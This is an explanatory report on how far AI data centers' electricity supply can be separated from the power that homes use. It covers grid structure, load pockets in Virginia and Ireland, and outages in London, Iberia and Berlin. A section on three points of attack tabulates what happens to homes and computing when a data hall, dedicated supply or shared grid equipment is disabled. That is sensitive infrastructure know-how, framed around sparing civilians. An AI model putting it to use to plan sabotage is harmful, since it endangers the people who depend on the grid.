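# How separable AI data-center power supply is from civilian electricity grids

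## What ties an AI data center to the power that homes use?

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. The largest ones need as much electricity as a city. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, in Texas, will need enough to serve the population of Seattle. According to the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), a nonprofit of power engineers, many new data centers and other large sites need between 500 megawatts (MW) and 1.5 gigawatts (GW) each. Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* compares the tens of gigawatts that AI computing drew worldwide in mid-2026 with the peak demand of New York state. Many of these sites buy their electricity from the same grid that supplies the homes around them.

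Drones struck data centers in the Gulf in 2026, and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime, would have states threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. Disabling a data center or cutting off its power amounts to an attack on a city if homes, hospitals and water pumps lose power too, but the harm to civilians could be much smaller if they keep it. Separability, as used here, means the degree to which a data center can lose power or be destroyed without homes losing power, and homes can lose power without the data center losing it. It depends partly on where the wires run and how much spare capacity they have, and partly on how the site's own equipment responds in the first seconds of a disturbance.

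### Where the two paths part

Electricity for a home starts at a generator, typically at 10,000 to 25,000 volts. A transformer near the power plant raises the voltage to between 100,000 and 765,000, and the transmission system, a network of long lines on steel towers, carries the electricity in bulk toward populated areas. The *Reliability Primer* (2024), by the staff of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), explains that high voltage reduces the power that lines lose as heat. A line with resistance R that carries a current I loses power equal to I²R. For a given amount of power delivered, doubling the voltage halves the current and cuts the loss to a quarter.

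Close to the town, transformers at a substation lower the voltage again. The substation also has switches that connect or isolate lines. Distribution lines, which generally run below 100,000 volts, carry the power from there, and further transformers lower the voltage to the 120 and 240 volts that most American homes use.

Power for a large data center follows the same route as power for homes most of the way. *Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes how the data center then connects directly to the transmission system and handles the remaining steps on its own site. A transformer lowers the incoming supply to around 11,000 to 15,000 volts, a private network distributes it through the buildings, and more transformers lower it to about 400 volts for the racks of computers. In Virginia, lines of 230,000 volts are the preferred connection for modern data center campuses,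 according to JLARC, the state legislature's review body. That is far above the voltage of any line on a residential street.

The power supplies of a home and a data center separate at a transmission substation. Upstream, both depend on the same generators, lines, large transformers and substations. "Shared grid equipment" here means all of these except the generators. Downstream, each has its own equipment, so a tree that brings down a suburban wire doesn't affect the data center, and a fire in the data center's own substation doesn't necessarily affect homes.

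How far upstream a data center's power supply splits from that of homes varies with the size of the site. *Characterizing Large Loads* (Fitzmaurice, Tacke and colleagues, 2025) sorts large loads (a load is a demand for electricity, or the customer behind it) into three size classes. Loads of 50 to 99 MW generally fit into the existing grid with moderate upgrades. Those of 100 to 999 MW may need dedicated transmission upgrades or new substations, and those above 1,000 MW often need custom infrastructure. A smaller data center is therefore more likely to share equipment with a neighborhood. Even for a large one, a utility may build a new substation for that campus alone or for several customers, and only the local wiring diagram shows which.

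### Slack, and where it runs out

Sharing equipment matters partly because a failure can affect everyone who relies on it. Most single failures go unnoticed, though, because the transmission system is a mesh, with several routes between most points, and electricity flows along all of them at once. When one line goes out of service, its share of the flow moves to the others almost instantly.

When one part of the grid fails, the others can take over only if they have spare capacity. US operators therefore follow the N-1 rule, which requires that the system always be able to lose its most important single generator or transmission element without overloading what remains. After such a loss, operators have at most 30 minutes to adjust the system so that it could survive the next one. According to FERC, most areas go further and can lose two or more elements at once.

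A data center can use up this spare capacity. Suppose three lines, each able to carry 500 MW, feed an area with 900 MW of demand. If any one line fails, the other two can meet that demand because they can carry 1,000 MW. A new 200 MW data center would raise demand to 1,100 MW, which the three lines could still supply on an ordinary day. But if one line failed, the remaining two would be 100 MW short, and some customers would lose power. Real flows do not divide so neatly, but margins work in much the same way. A utility that follows the N-1 rule would have to build another line before it connected the data center.

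The example describes a load pocket, a small area of concentrated demand that depends on a limited set of lines and substations and can run short of power even when the wider grid has plenty. Loudoun County, in Northern Virginia, came close to being one. In 2022 the utility Dominion Energy stopped adding new data center load there for three months because of constraints on the regional transmission system. It then added new load in increments, and expected the constraints to last until 2025. JLARC, writing in 2024, took the pause as a sign that planning was working, which seems fair, because the utility delayed new customers rather than risk service to existing ones. The regional grid appeared to have enough generation for current demand, but it was short of capacity to bring power into the Loudoun area.

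Planners set these margins to cover failures caused by lightning, trees and worn-out parts. A deliberate attack or a war could disable more equipment at once than the margins cover, and a load pocket would probably be affected first.

### Frequency and voltage

A home and a data center on the same grid are connected by its wires and share its frequency. If they are near each other, they also share some of the same changes in voltage.

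Grids run on alternating current, which repeatedly reverses direction, completing 60 cycles a second in North America and 50 in Europe. The generators on one grid all turn in step with this frequency. Large grids store very little electricity, so generation has to match demand continuously, and the frequency shows whether it does. FERC compares the grid to a water tank that generators fill and customers drain, with the water level representing frequency. The level falls when customers take more than the generators supply and rises when customers suddenly take less.

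The sudden loss of one big generator in Kentucky lowers the frequency from Miami to Toronto because they share one grid. The spinning mass of the turbines resists the change for a moment, and devices called governors then raise the output of the remaining plants. If the frequency still falls too low, automatic equipment cuts off blocks of customers to save the rest of the system. Engineers call this load shedding, and it can leave homes without power even when nothing near them has broken.

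Voltage is similar to water pressure in a pipe and has to be managed more locally. Keeping it steady requires reactive power, which sustains the electric and magnetic fields in motors, transformers and lines but is hard to transmit over long distances. If voltage falls too low, it can collapse uncontrollably across an area, and if it rises too high, electricity can arc through or around insulation. Very light demand on a line tends to raise voltage.

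When a large data center suddenly stops drawing power, generation exceeds demand, and the grid's frequency and voltage rise. *Reliability Impacts of Large Loads* (Shamseldein, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could lead to a blackout. If the frequency rises far enough, some generators disconnect to protect themselves. The grid then has too little generation, as it would after losing a large power plant, so the frequency falls and the shortage can spread.

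How likely this is depends on the size of the loss relative to the grid. On July 10, 2024, data centers in the eastern United States dropped about 1,500 MW of demand after a fault on a transmission line. Frequency peaked at 60.047 cycles a second, according to *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a report by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids. Neither frequency nor voltage reached a dangerous level, though operators had to bring the voltage down. The affected grid, the Eastern Interconnection, covers about two-thirds of the continental United States and a good part of Canada. A small national grid would be far less able to absorb the same loss.

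The concentration of a data center's demand also matters. Grids have always had to cope with thousands of households switching things off, but households do this at different times and in different places. Shamseldein and colleagues point out that a 500 MW site behaves very differently from the same demand spread over thousands of customers, because all of it can disappear from one point at once.

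### What batteries and generators do

In the 2024 event, the data centers' own controls, not utility equipment, disconnected them from the grid and switched them to backup power. Most data centers have two layers of backup. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which is a bank of batteries or sometimes a flywheel, takes over the instant the incoming voltage becomes abnormal. It powers the computers for the seconds or minutes that backup generators, usually diesel, need to start. The generators can then power the site for much longer if they have fuel. They must also power the cooling, because densely packed chips cannot run for long without it.

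This arrangement protects the computers but does little for the grid, which loses the same demand whether a missile hits a data center or the data center switches to its own batteries. A site running on batteries can return to the grid within seconds, but takes much longer once it has started its generators.

Ride-through is the ability of equipment to stay connected during a brief disturbance in voltage or frequency. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Digital Assurance for Large Load Growth* (2026), equipment that disconnects needlessly pushes voltage and frequency further out of range, which can force other loads and generators to disconnect too. ESIG compares this pattern with the North American blackout of 2003, in which many generators disconnected together because of protection settings that each made sense alone.

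AI training has weakened the case for backup batteries. A bank or hospital cannot tolerate a gap of even a few seconds in its computing, but a training run can, because the software regularly saves a snapshot of its progress, called a checkpoint. If the power fails, the run loses the work done since the last checkpoint and resumes from there. Meier and colleagues report that centers built mainly for AI training typically have no UPS for their computers, since the batteries would cost more than the lost work. Such a center may still have generators, which let the computing resume after an interruption.

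### Four kinds of site

Differences in backup and in where the main supply comes from give four kinds of site.

A *grid-tied site with backup*, the traditional design, draws all its normal power from the public grid and keeps generators for emergencies. Epoch AI reports that plans for one data center in Project Rainier, which Amazon is building for Anthropic, include 238 diesel emergency generators.

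A *grid-tied site without backup* depends on the grid from one second to the next. The clearest example is Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), the company chose the location for its dependable utility supply and could therefore do without on-site generation and UPS systems for its GPUs, the chips that do the AI work. The statement covers only the GPUs, so other systems on the site may well have backup. Microsoft aims for 99.99 percent power availability, which would mean a little under an hour of outage a year. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* lists 321 MW of power for the computing equipment alone.

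A *hybrid site* has both its own power plant and a grid connection. Engineers call such a plant behind-the-meter generation because it sits on the customer's side of the utility's meter. An *islanded site* has only its own generation and no connection to the public grid.

Sites can move between these categories. In late 2025, Stargate Abilene was planned to start with on-site gas and connect to the grid later as it grew, which would change it from something like an islanded site to a hybrid one. Ostrovsky gives the usual motive, which is that grid connections have become a bottleneck and companies build gas plants to avoid the wait. Separation from the grid is thus mostly a by-product of companies wanting power sooner. Nobody seems to have chosen it to protect civilians, and a company may give it up as soon as it can get a grid connection.

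### Three tests and three points of attack

The phrase "separate from the grid" covers several distinct properties, and a data center may have one without the others. Three tests distinguish them.

1. *Can the computing be stopped while homes stay lit?* This is what matters to anyone who wants to disable AI computing and spare the population.
2. *Can homes go dark while the computing runs on?* If so, a blackout would hurt civilians and leave the computing intact, so anyone who attacked the grid to stop the AI would have done the harm for nothing.
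3. *Does the grid survive the sudden loss of the data center's demand?* Even a strike that touches nothing outside the fence removes a large load in an instant, and homes stay lit only if the grid can absorb the shock.

A bigger site is more likely to have its own substation and lines, so it is easier to cut off without disconnecting anyone else. But disconnecting it also removes more demand from the grid. A 1.5 GW campus might have almost entirely private wiring and still be the largest single loss of demand its region has to plan for.

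The answers also depend on what the attacker disables. The *data hall* is the building that holds the computers. The *dedicated supply* serves only the site and includes its substation, the line to that substation, and the site's own power plant if it has one. The *shared grid equipment* beyond these also supplies other customers. The outcomes below consider only the wiring and assume that backup works as designed.

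| Kind of site | Data hall disabled | Dedicated supply disabled | Shared grid equipment disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-tied with backup | Computing stops. Homes stay lit if the grid absorbs the lost demand. | Computing continues, perhaps after a gap, while fuel lasts. Homes as for the data hall. | Homes may go dark. Computing continues while fuel lasts. |
| Grid-tied without backup | Computing stops. Homes stay lit if the grid absorbs the lost demand. | Computing stops. Homes as for the data hall. | Homes may go dark, and computing may stop with them. |
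| Hybrid | Computing stops. The grid loses only what it was supplying. | Computing shrinks or stops, depending on which source survives. | Homes may go dark. Computing continues as far as the site's own plant can carry it. |
| Islanded | Computing stops. The grid loses nothing. | Computing stops unless the site has spare generation. The grid loses nothing. | Homes may go dark. Computing continues. |

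In the table, "Homes may go dark" covers outcomes from no effect, where the mesh has spare capacity, to a long outage in a load pocket. If a hybrid site's own plant fails and the site draws all its power from the grid, the grid gains a large load without warning, and frequency falls instead of rising. An islanded gas plant may burn fuel from a pipeline that also serves homes or public power stations, so a site with no electrical connection to the city can still share its fuel supply.

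Disabling shared grid equipment, shown in the right-hand column, is the worst case for civilians. At three of the four kinds of site, it can cut power to households while the computers keep running, at least until the diesel runs out. The computing reliably fails along with the homes only at a site without backup, and even there, loss of the dedicated supply would have stopped the computing without blacking out a neighborhood.

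## How much of the local electricity do data centers take in Virginia, Ireland and elsewhere?

Data centers use a small share of the world's electricity but a very large share in a few places. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), which relies on figures from the International Energy Agency, puts their use in 2025 at 485 terawatt-hours, about 1.5 percent of what the world generated. The share was about 5 percent in the United States and more than a quarter in Virginia. Where the share is that high, a transmission failure is more likely to involve both data centers and households.

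### Northern Virginia

In August 2026 Dominion Energy gave new preliminary figures to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and several other states. The figures accompany Wharton's *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026). The maximum load is about 4,250 MW in the largest load pocket, in Loudoun County, and about 2,190 MW in the one in neighboring Prince William County. Two smaller pockets lie farther south, with 519 MW in Mecklenburg County and 384 MW in East Richmond.

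A Virginia town of 10,000 people uses about 10 MW, according to JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024). At that rate, the Loudoun pocket at its peak draws as much power as a city of more than 4 million people, far more than live in the county.

The four maximums add up to about 7,340 MW, but the pockets do not peak at the same time, so their combined load stays below that. Dominion puts data centers at 27 percent of the previous record peak in its zone, the part of PJM's grid that its lines serve. Recent records have all been close to 25,000 MW, so 27 percent would be roughly 6,700 or 6,800 MW. Dominion does not say whether the pocket totals include the homes and shops inside the pockets.

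Data centers' share of the record peak probably understates their share on an ordinary day, because their demand stays fairly level while heating and air conditioning cause the peaks. The zone's two highest peaks both came in 2026, on a 13-degree day in February and a 100-degree day in July. Just before 8 a.m. on July 22, the whole zone was drawing about 17,400 MW. If data centers were taking at least 6,000 MW of that, their share was more than a third.

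### Ireland

Ireland's Central Statistics Office found that data centers used 5 percent of the country's metered electricity in 2015 and 21 percent in 2023. Its newest figure, from July 2026, is 23 percent for 2025, or 7,663 of 32,986 gigawatt-hours. Irish homes used 28 percent. Total consumption rose by about a third over the decade, and data centers account for roughly three-quarters of the increase.

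These figures are more reliable than most because they come from meters, but meters don't show what the electricity is used for. To identify data centers, CSO staff examined about 2.6 million meters, searching for the names of known operators and checking what the heaviest users did. A few sites used most of the electricity, so missing some small ones would barely change the total. In *Energy on this island*, FactCheckNI cautions that there is no generally agreed definition of a data center and says Ireland's share may be the highest in the world.

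Most of this load is in and around Dublin. Data centers take roughly half of all metered electricity in Dublin and neighboring Meath, according to *Re-balancing the digital bargain*, the Irish law firm Philip Lee's account of the energy regulator's December 2025 decision. KPMG's *Ireland's data centre policy reset* puts Dublin's operating data-center capacity at 1,150 MW in the first half of 2025, second in Europe only to London's 1,189 MW. Actual use is lower than capacity, and the CSO's total for the whole country averages about 875 MW over the year.

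A megawatt of demand also has a larger effect on the Irish grid than in Dominion's zone. EirGrid's *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026) puts peak demand on the whole island, including Northern Ireland, at about 7.5 GW, less than a third of the record in Dominion's zone. Dominion's zone is part of the much larger Eastern Interconnection, whereas Ireland is connected to other power systems only by direct-current cables. These cables can carry power in or out, but they don't tie the island's frequency to a larger grid's, so Ireland has to absorb disturbances largely on its own.

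EirGrid, which runs the transmission system, has contracts for 2 GW of data centers, mostly in greater Dublin. If they all used their full allowance, they would take nearly a third of Ireland's electricity demand. The regulator, the CRU, cites a similar forecast of 31 percent by 2034. But that forecast starts from 9.4 TWh in 2025, when metered use was less than 7.7 TWh. Either the forecast covers more kinds of customer than the metered figure, or demand is already growing more slowly than forecast.

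### Other clusters

London's data center cluster is about as large as Dublin's, but greater London uses more electricity than all of Ireland and belongs to a far larger grid, so its data centers take a smaller share of the electricity and losing them would disturb the system less. In the United States, nearly half of data center capacity is in five regional clusters, according to the IEA, as quoted by Our World in Data. The American Public Power Association lists several states besides Virginia where data centers take more than a tenth of the electricity.

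| Place | Data centers' share | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 1.5% | Electricity generated, 2025 | Our World in Data |
| United States | 5% | Electricity used | Our World in Data |
| Iowa and Oregon | 11% each | Electricity used in the state | American Public Power Association |
| Nebraska | 12% | Electricity used in the state | American Public Power Association |
| North Dakota | 15% | Electricity used in the state | American Public Power Association |
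| Ireland | 23% | Metered consumption, 2025 | CSO |
| Dominion's zone | 27% | Previous record peak | Wharton |
| Dublin and Meath | About half | Metered consumption | Philip Lee |

Data centers' share of electricity use rises as the area measured around them shrinks, so redrawing the boundary can make it look very high or very low. The relevant boundary for separability is the set of lines and substations that a data-center cluster and its neighbors both depend on. Few published figures use this boundary, though Dominion's load pockets probably come closest to it.

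### Why data centers gather near cities

Data processing companies settled in Northern Virginia in the mid-20th century to be near their federal customers, and in the 1990s an internet exchange point, where networks connect to one another, attracted telecommunications firms. JLARC attributes later growth to a strong fiber network, cheap and reliable electricity, and available land. Data centers also benefited from being close to one another because they could share information faster, and the region developed a workforce that knew how to build and run them.

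Distance matters because of latency, the time data takes to travel between a data center and its user. Payment systems and video streams work better with a short delay, so companies that host such services pay for sites near their customers.

Virginia has exempted data centers from sales tax on computers and other equipment since 2010. About 90 percent of the industry uses the exemption, which saved it $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year. Over the last decade, the exemption made up 53 percent of the state's spending on business incentives, according to Axios' *Watchdog* (2025). Companies told JLARC that it was an important factor in where they build. Most competing states offer something similar, however, so the exemption probably does more to keep Virginia competitive than to explain why the cluster formed there.

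Spare grid capacity did much to make Dublin's data-center cluster possible. In the 1970s and 1980s, Ireland built 220,000-volt and 400,000-volt lines to supply the capital's people and industry. According to EirGrid, the spare capacity on those lines allowed the country to contract for 2 GW of data centers without significantly reinforcing the network. Little of that capacity is left, and households are adding demand as they switch to electric heating and cars.

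Where data centers cluster, they share a high-voltage network with nearby suburbs, even if they have their own substations. JLARC found that a third of Virginia's data centers were near residential areas, partly because some local zoning rules did not treat them as industrial buildings. Clusters in different counties are not electrically independent either. In July 2026, a fault on one 230,000-volt line led data centers in both Loudoun and Prince William counties to switch to backup power.

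Concentrating data centers in one area can also weaken the local supply, even without the equipment failures planners normally worry about. EirGrid warns that very large loads in one place can lower the voltage and, in the most extreme cases, when something else on the network has already failed, could make it collapse.

### Remote AI campuses

Data centers for AI training have less need to be near a city. A training run can take weeks and no customer is waiting on each calculation, so latency hardly matters and a company can build wherever it finds land and power. Ostrovsky notes that many data centers are far from densely populated areas. Stargate Abilene in West Texas and Huawei's Horinger data center in Inner Mongolia are both outside the old clusters.

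Such a campus can take a larger share of local electricity than the Loudoun cluster does. Abilene has about 125,000 residents, who by JLARC's rule of thumb would use around 125 MW, though air conditioning in Texas may raise that figure. The campus will need roughly ten times as much. But far fewer households could lose power along with it than in the suburbs of Washington or Dublin. A high share of local electricity is therefore a poor guide to how many civilians a failure would affect, unless one also knows how many people the same lines serve.

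Not all large AI data centers are remote. The one that trained xAI's Grok 4 is in Memphis, close enough to homes that levels of nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant, rose in nearby neighborhoods after the company installed gas turbines. Developers may also return to building near cities as more of AI's electricity goes to inference, which means running finished models for users. *The IEA Weighs in*, from the newsletter currentclimatedp, interprets the IEA's 2026 findings this way and suggests that fairly modest data centers will be built around cities, in contrast to remote gigawatt training campuses. That is speculative, since many AI tasks take seconds or minutes to compute, and a few extra milliseconds of data travel would make little difference to them.

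### How much of the load is AI

Most of what data centers do is still not AI but hosting email, banking, video and the cloud services that businesses and governments rent. AI-focused sites used 155 of the 485 TWh that data centers consumed in 2025, or about a third. Our World in Data estimates that AI-focused data centers use about 2 percent of all electricity in the United States, which would be two-fifths of what all US data centers use.

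The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that electricity use by AI-focused data centers rose 50 percent in 2025, against 17 percent for data centers as a whole. Combined with the consumption totals, those rates imply that AI-focused sites accounted for nearly three-quarters of the year's growth. The IEA expects their consumption to triple between 2025 and 2030, when they would use about as much as all other data centers combined.

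"AI-focused" describes a whole building, but an ordinary cloud data center may also have some halls full of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would take about 30 GW, which is the chips' rated power multiplied by 2.5 to cover cooling, networking and other equipment. The IEA's 155 TWh averages out to about 18 GW. Some of the gap must come from chips that were idle, running below full power or not yet installed for the whole year. Some may also come from AI work inside buildings that the IEA counts as ordinary, though nobody seems to know how much.

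There is even less evidence on AI's share of individual clusters, because Dominion and the CSO count data centers without separating AI from other computing. If the global and American proportions held in Loudoun, AI would account for roughly 1,400 to 1,700 MW of the pocket's maximum. The true figure could be much lower, because the cluster developed around internet traffic, government data and cloud hosting, or higher, because much of the county's capacity is new.

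Ireland's meter readings allow a slightly better guess at AI's share. In 2022, before ChatGPT set off the current boom, data centers there used 5,273 gigawatt-hours, 69 percent of what they used in 2025. Even if all the growth since then were AI, it would make up about 31 percent of the data center load and 7 percent of the country's electricity. This assumes that the 2022 load included little AI and that operators have not replaced many older servers with AI chips. Growth in Dublin has come mostly from earlier commitments, because the regulator in effect halted new grid connections there in 2021.

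Megawatts are a rough measure of AI computing, since newer chips tend to do more work with the same power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* is a better source, a database that estimates the computing capacity of individual sites from satellite images and permits. The 86 sites it covered by September 2026 had an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. The other 56 percent is harder to locate, and some of it presumably runs in Loudoun and Dublin, in the same buildings as people's email and bank records.

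## When shared grid equipment is lost, who goes dark and who keeps computing?

Three recent outages suggest what happens when shared grid equipment fails. A substation caught fire in London in March 2025, the grid of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed that April, and arsonists blacked out part of Berlin in January 2026. Households lost power in all three, but most of the data centers whose status is known kept running.

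### A substation fire in west London

The North Hyde substation in west London supplies homes, shops, railways, part of Heathrow Airport and several data centers. At 11:21 p.m. on March 20, 2025, one of its three large transformers failed and caught fire. In its official *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025), NESO, the company that operates Britain's electricity system, concluded that moisture had most likely entered one of the transformer's insulated connectors and caused a short circuit. The substation's owner had recorded a warning sign in 2018 and failed to act on it. The police found nothing suspicious.

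For 28 minutes nobody lost power, because a standby transformer took over as planned. Then the fire damaged the transformer next to it, and the whole substation lost its supply. The outage cut off 66,919 customers of the main local distributor, SSEN Distribution, and 4,736 customers of smaller network companies. Each customer is a connection, not a person, so probably well over 100,000 people lost electricity. The outage also affected Hillingdon Hospital, several railway and Underground stations and about fifteen sets of traffic signals.

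Three large data centers, belonging to Ark, Virtus and CyrusOne, lost the same supply at the same moment and kept operating on their own generators. The fire is a useful natural experiment because one piece of shared grid equipment failed for everybody at once, and what happened next depended on what each customer had on its own premises. Some of the circuits leaving the substation fed only data centers, which owned them, but those circuits could not deliver power once the substation failed.

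Heathrow's closure shows that a second power supply can't keep a site running if switching to it takes hours. The airport has three independent supply points and lost only one. But some of its critical systems depended on that one, and its engineers had to switch them to the others by hand, which they had always expected to take 10 to 12 hours. The airport closed for most of the next day. The data centers did not have to wait for engineers to reroute power because they had generators ready to run their computers.

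SSEN began reconnecting people just after midnight, using cables from neighboring substations. It had restored about 42,000 customers by 12:47 a.m. By 4 a.m. those cables could carry no more, and 4,868 households still had no electricity. Nearly all of SSEN's customers had power again by 12:24 p.m., about 12.5 hours after the outage began, and the smaller companies' customers had it back by 3 p.m.

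The data centers stayed off the grid for about twice as long. SSEN asked them to remain disconnected, or to draw no more than 1 MW, until one of the large transformers was back in service, which took about 25 hours. The companies told NESO that they kept using their generators until they were satisfied that the grid could meet their full demand. Their backup power therefore helped their neighbors, because it let SSEN give its scarce capacity to households while the data centers kept computing.

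The outage barely affected the rest of the country. Britain was using 23,540 MW when the fire started, and the outage removed about 96 MW, or 0.4 percent, of that demand. Frequency and voltage stayed within their limits.

Three sites are a small sample, and NESO does not say what they were computing. They were probably doing ordinary commercial work for many customers, the kind operators protect most carefully, so their success is weaker evidence of how a campus that trains AI models would fare.

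### Spain and Portugal without power

After the North Hyde fire, SSEN could borrow power from nearby substations, and fuel trucks could reach the data centers on open roads. Operators in Spain and Portugal had neither advantage on April 28, 2025. Both mainland grids went down completely at 12:33 p.m., as voltage rose quickly and generators disconnected one after another. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, ranks it as the most severe blackout on the European system in more than 20 years. Citing the association's final report, the trade publication Digital Substation puts the loss at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, all of the demand at the time.

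Restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. According to Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, 99.95 percent of demand was back by 7 a.m. the next day.

Most large data centers kept running during the blackout in Spain and Portugal. Beck Peccoz (2025), in *Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery*, a talk on behalf of the Spanish internet exchange ESpanix, lists the main data centers among the services that never stopped, "with one notable exception". Airports, hospitals and the water supply are on the same list, while small data centers are on a list of things that failed over the following hours. *After the mega blackout*, a guest commentary in Organisator, adds that the data centers of Equinix, one of the largest operators, ran throughout in both countries.

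Internet traffic is a more independent check. Hohlfeld's *When the Lights Went Out* reports that traffic at four of the peninsula's largest exchange points fell by 33 to 70 percent within minutes, then settled at the level of an ordinary night. It would have fallen much further if the data centers had gone down. Traffic fell mainly because users' home routers and office computers had no power. emergenCITY's *What happens to the Internet when the power goes out*, an account of the same study by the research center behind it, notes that business and gaming traffic almost vanished, while traffic passing through the region held up.

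*Characterizing the Role of Power Grids in Internet Resilience* (2023) points out that the routers between a data center and its users may lack backup power even if the data center has plenty, so a running computer can still be unreachable. During the Iberian blackout, Portugal's MEO, which had invested heavily in batteries, kept much of its network going, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Iberian Blackout Highlights Gaps in Telecom Network Resiliency* (2025), but at another operator more than 90 percent of subscribers lost service for over 24 hours. Losing the network matters a good deal for a chatbot serving local users but very little for a training run.

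Some backup generators did fail. Hours into the blackout, diesel generators at one large data center began to give out, and parts of the building lost power. Hohlfeld found that this disrupted global internet routing more than the national blackout had. *Spain* (2025), a status log from the hosting company M247, records a similar failure in Madrid, where a generator broke down under load. Staff fixed it the same day but were then still trying to restore a bare minimum of power. This may be the same data center, and perhaps also the exception in Beck Peccoz's list, but none of the three accounts identifies it.

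MareNostrum 5, a supercomputer in Barcelona, is the Spanish machine most like an AI training site. Oliveros and Dionis (2025), in *Los centros de investigación científica, sin incidencias por el apagón*, reported on May 1 that it was working normally, but did not say whether it had kept running during the blackout. The ALBA synchrotron, a particle accelerator that also uses a lot of power, shut down everything except its essential systems. A supercomputer center might reasonably do the same, since many scientific calculations can wait a day.

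### Batteries, generators and diesel

The usual sequence, from batteries to diesel generators, can go smoothly. In October 2025, a grid disturbance triggered it at an Equinix data center in Barcelona. ITLDC's *Utility Power Disturbance* (2025), a notice from a hosting company with servers there, reports that every customer switched automatically to generator power with no effect on their equipment. The site also had one more generator than it needed (N+1 redundancy), so a single generator failure would not have stopped it.

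From then on, the site depends on the fuel in its tanks. Published figures for how long the fuel lasts vary widely. The minimum in the table comes from the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers. Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026, *SPARC*) cite it in a study of how the internet depends on the grid.

| Site or rule | Running time on backup | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Uptime Institute minimum | 12 hours at design load | Shreedhar and colleagues |
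| Data centers in general | 24 to 48 hours | *Characterizing the Role of Power Grids in Internet Resilience* |
| Barcelona site, during the April 2025 blackout | At least 37 hours remaining | M247 |
| Equinix-run Barcelona site, October 2025 | More than 30 hours | ITLDC |
| High-security biology laboratory, Spain | 8 hours, plus stored diesel | Oliveros and Dionis |

Part of the variation probably comes from how full the buildings are. "Design load" is the most power the site is built to use. A half-empty data center burns fuel at perhaps half the rate it would at design load, so the same tanks would last about a day.

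Without a delivery, a site holding only the minimum 12 hours of fuel and running at full load would have gone down four hours before the grid came back in the Spanish blackout. Shreedhar and colleagues count eight grid failures that official investigators have documented. In four of them, in Italy, Texas, Ukraine and Iberia, some customers had no power for more than 12 hours. The London data centers also ran on backup power for more than 12 hours, so they either held more than the minimum or received fuel during the day.

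Refueling generators requires fuel in a depot, working pumps, a truck with a driver, and a clear road. In Spain, the filling stations had no electricity, and the roads were jammed because the traffic lights and trains had stopped. Beck Peccoz says logistics was the key factor in what failed, as operators couldn't refill their tanker trucks and generators ran out of fuel. One small data center in Madrid, with a single generator, kept running on fuel employees took from their cars and had 20 minutes of fuel left when the power returned. A public water company had a tanker stuck in traffic until the police escorted it through.

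Oil refineries need electricity too. Argus Media's *Repsol sees Spanish refineries back to normal in a week* (2025) reports that the company's five Spanish refineries all regained power the same evening, but needed three days to restart the units that distill crude oil and up to a week to restart the rest. Spain presumably had enough diesel in storage to cover that gap. But if a blackout lasted weeks, the loss of grid power to refineries would also cut the supply of fuel to backup generators.

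Big diesel generators burn roughly a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour, so a medium-sized AI campus drawing 100 MW would use about 25,000 liters an hour, or 600,000 liters a day. That is about 20 road tankers a day. During the blackout, Spain's military emergency unit delivered 2,200 liters to the national research council, which was enough for several of its facilities but would have run a 100 MW data center for about five minutes.

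Hospitals, water companies and phone networks all need diesel in a long blackout, and a cluster of data centers could take much of what the available trucks can carry. A count of darkened homes doesn't include the harm this could do to civilians. There is no sign that this happened in London, where the outage affected one district for a day. In a longer and wider outage, a government might have to decide who gets the fuel, and it seems unlikely to put a training run ahead of a hospital.

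A data center can also fail before its generators run out of fuel. Standby generators are switched off most of the time, and running them for days at high load during a long outage tends to expose worn parts. Hot weather can strain the grid and a data center's cooling at the same time. *Characterizing the Role of Power Grids in Internet Resilience* describes a heat wave in which Google and Oracle lost cooling at data centers in London while the heat was also causing problems at power stations.

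Few people had planned for communication problems. ESpanix had an emergency satellite phone, but it was useless because the phones of everyone it wanted to call had stopped working. Engineers at one of its member networks resorted to exchanging messages through their routers' management ports. ESpanix has since changed its plan so that a senior executive goes to the data center in person when the power fails.

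### Four days in Berlin

On January 3, 2026, arsonists cut the power to part of south-west Berlin, causing the city's longest blackout since 1945. Berlin's government told the city's parliament that about 45,400 households were affected. *Consequences of the Berlin blackout*, by the Polish research institute OSW, puts the number of people affected at around 100,000, and also lists more than 2,200 businesses and 74 care homes.

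A far-left organization called the Volcano Group claimed responsibility. Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure* reports that the group said it was targeting the fossil fuel economy and the energy that AI and other digital technology consume. The attack is a rare case of people citing AI's demand for electricity as a reason for disabling equipment that supplied homes.

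The harm to residents is well documented. About 10,000 households had power again within a day, but DW's *German prosecutors open terror probe into Berlin blackout* (2026) reports that 24,700 were still without it on the fourth day, in the middle of winter. Some 20 schools stayed closed. The city parked buses in the streets as places to get warm and kept swimming pools open around the clock so people could shower. The local grid operator, Stromnetz Berlin, reports in *Steglitz-Zehlendorf* (2026) that it restored power to everyone in under 100 hours, finishing on January 7. Permanent repairs were due to take until the end of the year.

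It is much less clear whether any computing stopped. Computer Weekly, OSW and DW do not mention any data center going down or staying up. OSW describes the district as affluent and residential, so it may have contained few sizable data centers, and a large one would very likely have had generators. The lack of reported failures is weak evidence that none occurred, since a company might not announce that its backup had failed, but a major loss of service would have been hard to hide for four days.

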